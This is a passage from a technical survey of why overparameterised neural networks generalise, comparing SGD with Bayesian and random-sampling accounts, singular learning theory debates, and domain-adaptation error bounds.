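The posterior probability is heavily concentrated on functions with low error. More than half of all possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. For such rare labellings to hold most of the posterior probability, each has to be vastly more probable than a typical one. Mingard and colleagues checked this by flipping randomly chosen test labels and computing the posterior probability of the resulting functions. On average, the logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. Functions with more errors were also more complex, as measured by the critical sample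 ratio.

The agreement on 913 functions is weaker evidence than 913 separate tests would be. Mingard and colleagues found that a few of the test images were much harder than the others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error probabilities of single images predicts the probability of a whole labelling. Just ten hard images, each classified either correctly or incorrectly, would give 1,024 functions. Much of the agreement arises because the same images are hard for both SGD and the Gaussian process, and the two methods have similar error rates on each one.

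### Other data and networks

The match was weaker in some of the other experiments with squared error. The table shows how much of each method's probability falls on functions that both methods found.

| Data | Training method | Shared functions, trained networks (%) | Shared functions, Gaussian process (%) | Average error, trained (%) | Average error, Gaussian process (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
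| MNIST | SGD | 97.70 | 99.96 | 1.88 | 1.61 |
| Film reviews | Adadelta | 77.0 | 54.1 | 5.22 | 5.04 |
| Radar signals | Adam | 99.8 | 43.1 | 4.59 | 5.41 |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels random | SGD | 24.3 | 99.3 | 13.4 | 5.80 |

Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each parameter. The film-review experiment trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. That experiment had only 2,200 training runs, so part of the mismatch comes from the small sample.

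The results in the last row differ substantially. With a fifth of the training labels randomised, SGD found nearly all the functions that were probable under the Gaussian process, but it usually ended at others, and its error was more than twice that of the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels weaken the posterior's bias, so no small group of functions dominates and the details of training matter more.

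For convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, the probabilities of labellings after training were again correlated with their probabilities under the Gaussian process. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, made one labelling with a single error more probable under both. With max-pooling and squared error, both methods gave the same labelling more than 99% of the time. This supports the view that changing the architecture can improve generalisation by changing the prior.

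The amount of data also mattered. The functions that the Gaussian process found made up only about 40% of the probability under Adagrad, another variant of SGD, with 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, but nearly all of it with 5,000 or more.

### The neural tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks that fit the data by chance. Another theory describes infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent in very small steps. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

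Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the list of rates at which the output for x changes with each parameter. After a small step to reduce the squared error on an example x′, the output for x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′) times the error on x′. In the infinitely wide limit the parameters move so little that Θ stays constant throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and its final outputs have a formula much like the one for the Gaussian process.

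Methods with similar average errors can still find different functions. On MNIST, the NTK's average error was 1.69%, close to that of SGD and the Gaussian process. But the functions it produced accounted for only 77.5% of the probability under the Gaussian process and 65.8% under SGD. The NTK put too much probability on one function with two errors and missed others that both SGD and the Gaussian process found fairly often. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the NTK's infinitely small training steps were responsible but hadn't confirmed it.

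### What the optimiser changes

All the networks in the next table used the same architecture, the same 10,000 MNIST images and cross-entropy loss, so P_B(f|S) was the same for all of them. Any difference in error comes from the training method.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13 |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20 |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67 |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14 |
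| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63 |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23 |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02 |

P_B(f|S) predicted well which functions each optimiser found most often, but the highest error in the table is 2.6 times the lowest. Smaller batches helped Adam here, whereas larger batches helped with squared error. Training for 64 more passes after reaching zero training error reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought its probabilities closer to P_B(f|S).

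Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. They use the posterior to answer the first, and treat the choice of optimiser and batch size as part of the second. This is reasonable if the comparison is with random guessing, which has an error of 50%. To an engineer, reducing the error from 2.67% to 1.02% is a large gain, although on this test set the difference is fewer than two images.

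Other evidence suggests that no particular optimiser is essential. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two that don't use gradients. The results differed, but all thirteen did far better than a linear model.

Mingard and colleagues offer an informal argument for why training should find functions in proportion to their volume in parameter space. These volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, and a function with a larger volume usually also has a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, training would have to favour the smaller one by an enormous factor to reverse the order. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, which finds the shapes that the largest number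 of genetic sequences produce.

A more formal argument, from physics, is that gradient descent with a little random noise, equal in all directions, eventually samples from a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in SGD is not equal in all directions, reaching this equilibrium could take far too long, and most of these training runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues therefore treat the link as a useful analogy rather than a proof.

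### Small tests and wide networks

The method works only for small test sets. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so 200 images would take about a trillion runs. Mingard and colleagues tried a second set of 100 MNIST images and got similar results. But all the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the comparison can't show whether training and random sampling agree on other kinds of input. This is discussed in a later section.

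A million runs also can't reveal outcomes much rarer than one in a million. If SGD reached some function with high error once in a billion runs, and random sampling did so once in 10²⁰, the experiment would miss the difference. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that P_SGD falls with error as P_B does over the whole range. They studied mostly image classification with low error, and mainly used one training set and one test set. The optimiser may matter more on harder problems, and they suggest averaging over many training sets. They don't claim to fully explain how the prior and the structure of the data combine to produce good generalisation.

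Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. This objection affects only the random-sampling side of the comparison, because the trained networks were finite. Mingard and colleagues also checked the small network with seven input bits and two layers of 40 units, where they could sample parameters directly. They drew 10¹⁰ random settings and kept those that correctly labelled 32 of the 128 inputs. The posterior probabilities were again of the same order of magnitude as SGD's. With the cross-entropy loss, SGD made the most likely function about twice as probable as random sampling did. That difference is small on this scale but can noticeably change the average error.

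The more serious limitation is that an infinitely wide network doesn't learn features. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers change during training to represent whatever helps with the task, such as edges and textures in images. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) explains that in the infinite-width limit, training changes neither the statistics of the hidden weights nor the separation between classes in the hidden layer. Both change when the width is proportional to the number of training examples. The MNIST network had about ten training images for each unit in a layer, so it was not obviously close to the infinite limit.

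*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) suggests why the approximation may still work at such sizes. According to studies of networks whose width is proportional to the number of examples, these networks learn features only to a limited extent, which makes them equivalent to a well-tuned method with fixed features.

Learning features greatly reduces error on some tasks. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with their own NTKs. One task used staircase functions, which add up terms of increasing length, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, so that learning each term helps with the next. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar errors up to about 10,000 images. Mingard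 and colleagues used easier images and mostly 10,000 examples or fewer, which may be why a method without feature learning did so well in their experiments.

However, networks whose hidden layers change more don't necessarily generalise better. Göring, London and colleagues found that several standard measures of feature learning were about as high for networks trained on shuffled labels as for those trained on true ones. In one experiment, rescaling the network's output removed the difference in how far the NTK changed but hardly affected the error.

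Bayesian sampling can also produce feature learning, so feature learning alone doesn't distinguish it from SGD. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied the posterior of finite-width two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. They found that the posterior contains feature learning, and that the networks abruptly align with the target function at a certain noise level or number of examples. According to *Beyond NNGP* (2026), the posteriors of finite networks differ systematically from the Gaussian process predictions. So if SGD and the Gaussian process disagree on a task that depends on features, the Gaussian process may be approximating the posterior poorly, and SGD may still be close to the true one. To settle this, researchers have to sample finite networks directly.

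### Guessing parameters until they fit

The direct method, known as guess-and-check, draws random parameters and tests them on the training set until one set classifies every example correctly. The number of draws needed rises steeply with the number of examples. Random guessing labels 16 two-class examples correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), tested random guessing on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. They trained it to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, using between 2 and 32 examples. The network was flexible enough to fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet networks found by guessing were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD. The researchers proposed that, among parameter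 settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't, and called this the volume hypothesis.

The comparison matched networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do far better without this matching, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein traced much of the apparent similarity between SGD and guessing to the scale of the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. A network with weights this large produces large outputs, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero and SGD effectively stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart using 16 images. With the large starting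 weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard, smaller scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Changing the scale doesn't affect guessing, because it leaves this ReLU network's classifications unchanged.

Whether the architecture supplies "most" of the bias depends on the measure. In this experiment, guessing raises accuracy from 50% to about 83%, and SGD adds another 13 points. But those 13 points cut the error by a factor of more than four, from 17.2% to 3.7%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found, which already fitted the training data, and it improved almost all of them. With so few examples, the functions that SGD finds must occupy only a small part of the region that fits the data.

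### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Making the network wider improved the results of SGD but left those of guessing about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Wider networks trained by SGD also separated the classes by a larger margin. Adding layers made the results of guessing worse and those of SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for very small training sets.

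In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) reached a different result about depth in a simpler model, matrix factorisation, where a product of several matrices has to reconstruct a matrix from partial information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and becomes inferior to gradient descent, but generalises better as depth, the number of matrices, increases. The effect of depth therefore depends on the model and task.

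Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can generalise well in deep ReLU networks. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can closely match the true function. The learner picks uniformly among the parameter settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which its output is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance is then at most about

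w·d·W·D/n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in many ways. In each layer, w units compute the small network's function. Their output must not depend on the other units, which restricts the roughly w·W weights that lead into them. The weights into the other units can take any value, because the w units don't use their output. If W is 1,000, w is 10 and D is 10, the network has about 10 million weights but only about 100,000 restricted ones. The small network's function therefore has a much larger share of the parameter space than one that needs every weight, so the prior-weighted bound is tighter for it. Buzaglo and co-authors had proved a version of this result in 2024 for weights with a limited set of values. Real-valued weights are almost never exactly zero, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the function survives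 small changes in all of them.

The theorem's bound is far too loose to be practical. In the same example, with a small network of three layers, ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic factor can be as large as 72. The bound then falls below 100% only after about 7 million examples, even without the constant. It also gets worse as W grows, so it doesn't explain why wider networks do better in practice. Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets in which an adversary has altered some labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is altered, the bound on the error for large samples is about W·ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is useful only when very few labels are wrong. The theorem does show that good generalisation doesn't always require an optimiser with a helpful bias.

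### More training data

A method from statistical physics can handle larger training sets than guess-and-check, though not as large as those Mingard and colleagues used. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used it to estimate how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted the weights to +1 or −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often. This correction lets it reach very rare settings, and the strength of the correction needed shows how rare they are. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

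For the smallest of the three networks, the table shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, and the test accuracy after gradient descent. Both data sets have ten classes. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
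|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as the training set grows. For all three networks on both data sets, the gap in accuracy between gradient descent and random sampling was smaller with 600 images than with 30. This fits the results of Mingard and colleagues, who found a close match with 10,000 images and a weaker one with 1,000. But some narrowing is inevitable as both accuracies approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling grew on MNIST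 and shrank on Fashion-MNIST.

Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by E. Yang and co-authors, who used larger training sets and methods from molecular dynamics. In many of their models, the most common solutions with low training loss generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. In one case, however, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough. An earlier study of small networks, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), also found that the most common solutions had much higher test accuracy than typical trained ones. No one has yet made such a direct count for a network of practical size.

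## Do these accounts explain why networks generalise?

The three accounts explain how a network with more parameters than training examples can generalise. They don't fully explain why networks generalise on photographs, speech and text, because none of them proves that a network's inductive bias matches such data. Joar Skalse and Daniel Murfet largely agreed on this in 2023, although they were on opposite sides of an argument about Watanabe's theory. Since then, critics have questioned whether Watanabe's large-sample formulas apply to networks of realistic size.

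### What the accounts have in common

All three accounts involve the marginal likelihood, P(S). The PAC-Bayes theorem, which developed from the counting arguments in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook, uses P(S) to bound the error. Watanabe's formula describes how its negative logarithm, the free energy, grows with the number of training examples. The prior over functions, P(f), shows which functions contribute most to P(S).

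However, the accounts use different likelihoods. In the work on function priors, Louis (2025) defines the likelihood of a function as 1 if it labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. Watanabe's likelihood is smooth, so parameters whose predictions are slightly wrong lose only a little probability.

This changes how the free energy grows. The most common function of the seven-bit network has a prior probability of about 1.1%. If it is the target, P(S) never falls below that value, so the free energy can't exceed about 4.5 nats, however many examples the learner sees. The volume of parameters that fit the data stops shrinking, which means λ is 0 in Watanabe's terms. With a smooth likelihood and numerical outputs, by contrast, hardly any parameters match the target exactly, so more data keep narrowing the region that fits and the free energy keeps growing like λ log n.

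So P(f) measures how much of the parameter space computes a function, while λ measures how fast the space of good parameters shrinks as the standard gets stricter. In Watanabe's formula, the total volume of a region affects only the term that stays bounded as n grows. That term eventually becomes negligible next to λ log n, but before then it can determine which region is more probable. If it favours region A over region B by a factor of 10²⁰, but A's λ is larger by 5, the two regions become equally probable at 10,000 examples. If the factor is 10²⁰⁰, they become equally probable at 10⁴⁰ examples.

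### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that Watanabe's theorems can't explain why networks generalise, because they also hold for models that generalise badly. A low λ means that many nearby parameters do almost equally well, but whether those parameters compute a simple function depends on how the model is built. Skalse calls the theorem about generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the learner. For small samples, that guarantee is of little use unless the prior also suits the problems we expect to face.

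Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training data point is f(1) = 1, and both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse claims that the model prefers a complicated solution because that solution has the lower λ. When a commenter objected that the constant seemed to have the most freedom, Skalse replied that the parameters were the wrong way round and corrected the example.

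λ is the same for both functions, however the parameters are arranged. For a given target, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, and its squared error contributes 1/2 to λ, regardless of how many factors the product has or whether its target value is zero. No parameter appears in two coefficients, so the contributions add up to 5/2 for every polynomial the model can compute. If the loss depended only on the input x = 1, λ would be 1/2 for every solution.

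The functions do differ in multiplicity, the number m in Watanabe's formula. One has m = 7 and the other m = 11, and the order of the parameters determines which function has the higher value. If the constant term is a product of five parameters and the x⁴ term has only one, x⁴ has the higher multiplicity. This lowers its free energy by 4 log log n, or about 9 nats at 10,000 examples. The corrected example therefore favours x⁴, as Skalse intended, but because of multiplicity rather than λ.

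### A counterexample that works

A model with one parameter, w, much like the one that Lau and colleagues used, makes Skalse's point correctly. Let w be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

f_w(x) = w⁴ + (1 − w⁴)x⁴.

Every value of w gives f_w(1) = 1, so every value fits the training example. At w = 0 the function is x⁴, and at w = 1 it is the constant 1. The table shows how much of the parameter space gives outputs close to each function's for inputs between −1 and 1.

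| Target | Excess loss near the target | λ | Share of w within 0.01 | Share of w within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | proportional to w⁸ | 1/8 | 32% | 10% |
| Constant 1 | proportional to (1 − w)² | 1/2 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |

The model is strongly biased towards x⁴, although most people would call the constant simpler. After seeing the training example, a Bayesian learner predicts 0.2 at x = 0, the average of w⁴, but the correct answer is 1 if the target is the constant.

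Watanabe's theorem holds here too. If the noisy examples cover the whole range of inputs, the learner's expected excess loss falls like 1/(8n) when the target is x⁴ and like 1/(2n) when the target is the constant, so it eventually learns either one. But we can't tell from λ whether the function that the model is biased towards early on is the one we should want.

Skalse also goes too far in saying that the theory ignores the parameter-function map, because λ is calculated from the map, as both examples show. But the theory does lack a theorem that the maps of neural networks give a low λ to the targets found in real data.

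### Murfet's reply

Murfet answered that λ measures how much extra information it takes to refine parameters that are already nearly right. This depends on the model, and λ was never meant to measure a function's complexity in isolation. A program's length on a standard computer is a different quantity, so the two can give different results.

In Murfet's view, Watanabe's theory comes close to answering the first of the two questions about generalisation, how such flexible models can generalise at all. Three points remain open:

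- whether formulas for large n are appropriate at the sizes used in practice;
- how the error of a Bayesian learner relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD;
- whether Watanabe's condition on the variance of the loss holds for real data.

On the second question, Murfet agrees that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. Theorists don't know what distinguishes networks from other singular models, or what makes data "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

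Murfet still thinks the theory makes progress on the second question, because it breaks the error into parts. Consider a learner that draws one parameter setting at random from the posterior. Its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the fit to each training example varies across the posterior. Explaining why networks generalise then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data.

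This formula is closer to practice than the one for Bayesian averaging, because a trained network also uses a single setting. It also describes the kind of random sampling that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD, although the likelihoods differ. Using a single setting can make the expected loss much larger. With the estimates of λ and ν from Watanabe's 18-weight experiment, the expected excess loss is 0.068 nats for a single random setting, compared with 0.028 for the averaged prediction.

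Skalse accepts that the link between λ, ν and the error is not trivial, but doubts that the first question was very mysterious. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable model, so a very large set of possible functions is no problem in itself. Wilson reaches the same conclusion in arguing for soft inductive biases.

Skalse also argues that theorems about unlimited data add little, because any learner that fits its data well and has a finite VC dimension will generalise eventually. The premise is true, but the VC bound is only a worst-case upper limit. Watanabe's formula gives the actual rate for a particular model and target, and two models with the same number of parameters can have very different rates.

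Murfet conceded that some introductions to singular learning theory had misled people, and said he had met researchers who believed it had already explained why networks generalise. That claim still appears in the published summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk by Jesse Hoogland. Murfet thinks the theory is mainly useful for understanding sudden transitions and the structures that form during training, and Skalse agrees that it may help there.

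### Does a low λ go with simplicity in networks?

Skalse and Murfet disagree more about what the mathematics proves than about actual networks. Skalse thinks a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but wants this stated as an extra assumption.

In the 15-parameter polynomial model, every function leaves the same number of directions free, so λ never changes. In a neural network, some functions leave more directions free than others. For example, a small ReLU network with one input computes a line with several bends. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and its position can vary along the straight stretch without changing the function. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves more directions free.

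Another argument is based on how much wider the network is than the target needs. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four. The spare unit can copy one of the others and share its output weight in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero and any input weights. These options lower λ. Under Kurumadani's rule, the upper bound on λ for a tanh network with nine hidden units, one input and one output is 1.5 if the target is zero, 2.4 if it needs one unit and 9 if it needs all nine.

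The learner therefore needs fewer examples when a small network can compute the target. Skalse objected that this amounts to assuming that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that the only assumption is about the world: that small networks describe real data well. But the argument also needs networks to favour functions that a smaller network can compute. The mathematics supports that claim, but only evidence about real data can show that such functions are common.

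### Skalse's own explanation

Skalse prefers the explanation that Mingard, Louis and their co-authors developed, in which the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions and SGD largely preserves that bias. Skalse argues that if we assume a low λ corresponds to a simple function, we no longer need Watanabe's theory to explain generalisation.

This explanation is also incomplete, because the simple function generalises well only if the true one is simple too. Skalse assumes that the functions behind real problems are more likely to have short descriptions than long ones, and grants that this is "an assumption about the real world" which mathematics can't establish. Goldblum and colleagues managed to compress the labels of real data sets, which supports the assumption. Skalse criticises singular learning theory for leaving out the same kind of assumption.

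The simplicity bias itself also needs explaining, and the upper bound on P(f) from algorithmic information theory doesn't explain it, because the bound applies equally to ordinary polynomial fitting, which can generalise badly. A commenter on Skalse's essay concludes that the real puzzle is why networks neglect fewer useful simple functions than other models do.

Skalse acknowledges that the bias is not exactly towards short programs and suggests that fully connected networks may favour functions that small logic circuits can compute. The claim about SGD is also approximate, as the experiments with small training sets showed.

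### Does the large-sample formula apply to real networks?

Dmitry Vaintrob has made the most detailed case against applying Watanabe's formula to networks of realistic size. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025) accepts that the formula is correct for any fixed network once n is large enough. But for a network with very many parameters, the required n may be enormous, in the worst case exponential in some power of the parameter count.

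Vaintrob also objects that singularities are fragile. If the excess loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Adding 0.0001w² raises λ to 1/2, because the new term is larger when w is very small. But that term hardly matters until n approaches 100 million, so with a million examples the learner behaves almost as if λ were still 1/4. Any real network is likely to have small imperfections like this. An estimate λ̂ made at finite n may therefore be useful even if it is not close to the theorem's λ.

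One of Vaintrob's examples is a product of two smaller matrices that has to approximate a given weight matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts in different directions. In trained networks, the i-th largest singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α) for most i, with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The values therefore shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and small. With α = 0.4, the 100th and 101st differ by less than half a percent, and the 1,000th is still 6% of the first. To apply Watanabe's formula, one would have to assume such a gap and treat the small values as exactly zero. Vaintrob reports that the formula then gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, but leaves out much of the calculation.

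The other example comes from modular addition, a task often used to study grokking. According to a theory of wide networks that Vaintrob cites, each hidden unit's weights behave like a random draw from a common distribution. The free energy depends mainly on that distribution, and no one singular point dominates it.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), also by Vaintrob, examines a case where the singularity is exact. A tanh network with 128 hidden units and 256 weights learns to output zero for every input. Its function can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves with more and more bends. The excess loss is the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrink rapidly for the later polynomials. With n examples, the learner can ignore any coefficient whose square is well below 1/n. The number of remaining coefficients grows only like (log n)²,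 so λ̂ can't grow faster than that. Vaintrob measured λ̂ by sampling and found roughly this growth, but warned that such sampling is easy to get wrong.

Vaintrob originally gave the final value of λ as 64 and concluded that λ̂ would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out that 64 is far too high. Aoyagi's formula gives 5.5 for 121 hidden units and 6 for 144, so the value for 128 units is between 5.5 and 6. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob accepted the correction, which Watanabe had also sent by email, but maintained that the main argument holds.

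The correction weakens that argument considerably. If λ̂ grows like (log n)², the log n required to reach a given value is proportional to the square root of that value, so replacing 64 with 5.7 cuts log n by about 70%. If reaching 64 took 10³⁰ examples, for instance, reaching 5.7 would take about 10⁹. That is still a huge sample for a network with 256 weights, but no longer astronomical. Gerraty also noted that the λ of a two-layer linear network stops depending on its width, so the argument doesn't extend to every smooth activation function. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks.

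In Vaintrob's example, λ̂ is below λ at ordinary sample sizes, so the network learns faster than Watanabe's formula λ/n implies. Vaintrob considers measurements of λ̂ valuable because they describe the volume of good parameters at the scale that matters for learning, whatever shape that volume has. The dispute therefore affects the common interpretation of λ̂ as a property of a singularity, but not the studies of trained networks that use λ̂.

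Murfet thinks only experiments can settle whether a large-sample formula works at a given sample size n. In the 2023 exchange, Murfet reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n, and called its usefulness for language models an open question. Vaintrob concedes that approximations often work long before a proof guarantees them.

The evidence so far is stronger for small networks than for large ones. In Watanabe's experiment with 18 weights, the upper bound of 6 on λ implies an excess loss of at most 0.03 at 200 examples, and the measured excess loss was 0.026. Vaintrob accepts that the formula can describe models with about 20 parameters and some highly symmetric larger ones. Researchers can't yet compare predicted and measured loss in this way for large transformers.

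### Describing the training process

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning has to describe training. They accept that networks are biased towards simple functions and that learning resembles compression, but neither claim explains how an architecture and a training method produce the bias. They expect the answer to depend on specific properties of networks and natural data. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict average quantities, such as the loss during training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They think researchers in singular learning theory share this goal but use different tools.

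Their best example concerns the learning rate. When gradient descent takes large steps, it overshoots from side to side in directions where the loss curves steeply. These oscillations push the parameters towards regions with less curvature. For several methods that use the whole training set at each step, researchers can closely predict the path of training by modelling it as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. This bias comes from the optimiser, so a comparison of volumes alone would miss it. But Simon and colleagues list among the open problems why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation, and whether networks minimise some precise measure of complexity and, if so, which one.

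They also report that very different architectures can learn almost the same function. In one experiment, two types of image generator turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Skalse instead emphasises that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise very differently. Both observations can be true if the architectures that researchers have kept share a bias that suits natural images.

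*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 response to Simon and colleagues, doubts that learning mechanics will become a theory of deep learning as a whole. It argues that the field has so far mainly explained effects that people already knew about. The main practical exception is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate as networks get wider, which lets engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. But the paper says engineers could have found these rules by experiment or from very simple models. Learning mechanics also does not aim to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

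In the discussion below the review, one commenter argued that theorists now understand training well enough to conclude that they are missing a theory of data. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation must refer to the structure of what the network learns. The learner's bias still matters, the reviewer added, since a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the data and the learner. They point out that images and sounds share statistical regularities, such as similar patterns at different scales, but nobody yet has a mathematical description of natural data that captures what networks learn from it.

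## What do the theories say about inputs outside the validated domain?

A network's validated domain is the range of inputs and conditions on which someone has checked its performance. People often use networks beyond it, for example on patients from a new hospital or photographs from a new camera. The PAC guarantees don't cover such uses, because they apply to error on the distribution the training examples came from. If the distribution changes, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how much the new inputs overlap with the old ones.

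### When old and new inputs overlap

Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on 0.1% of the road photographs in its validated domain, and 2% of those photographs show night scenes. Its owner then uses it only at night. In the worst case, all the mistakes were on night scenes, and the error rate at night is 0.1/2, or 5%.

The same reasoning works for any two distributions with densities p (old) and q (new). If q(x) is at most w times p(x) for every input x, then no set of inputs becomes more than w times as probable as before. The inputs that the classifier gets wrong are one such set, so

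error under q ≤ w · (error under p).

In the example, w is 50 because each night scene is 50 times as probable as before. The argument assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same.

The old error rate can come from a test set instead of a theorem. If a network labels 10,000 independent test images without a mistake, we can be 99% confident that its error is below 0.046%. Its error on any distribution with w = 50 is then below 2.3%.

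*Domain adaptation* is the study of when a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. For the conjunctions of 20 variables, 532 examples guaranteed an error of at most 5% on the original distribution. To guarantee 5% on every distribution with a density ratio of w = 50, the learner needs an error of at most 0.1% on the original distribution, which takes about 26,600 examples.

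This remedy becomes impractical when inputs have many features. If 20 independent features each have a density ratio of up to 1.5, the ratio for whole inputs can reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. An old error of 0.1% then only bounds the new error at about 330%, which is no guarantee because error can't exceed 100%.

Where the old density is zero, w is infinite and more data can't help. Suppose the learner of the concept "medium build" sees only men taller than 5'6", although the true rule starts at 5'4". Its rectangle can't extend below 5'6", so it rejects every man of 5'5", including those who have a medium build, even though its error on the original population can be as small as we like.

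### Comparing domains without new labels

Some guarantees don't need a density ratio. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error in a new domain when the learner has labelled examples from the old domain but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. The bound has three terms:

new error ≤ old error + D + J.

To find D, take any two hypotheses in the class and compare how often they disagree in the old domain with how often they disagree in the new one. D is the largest such difference over all pairs. J is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as λ, but it has nothing to do with Watanabe's coefficient.)

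The proof compares the learner's hypothesis h with the hypothesis h* that achieves J. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in the new domain. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in the old domain. In the old domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus D plus J, where J is the sum of the old and new errors of h*.

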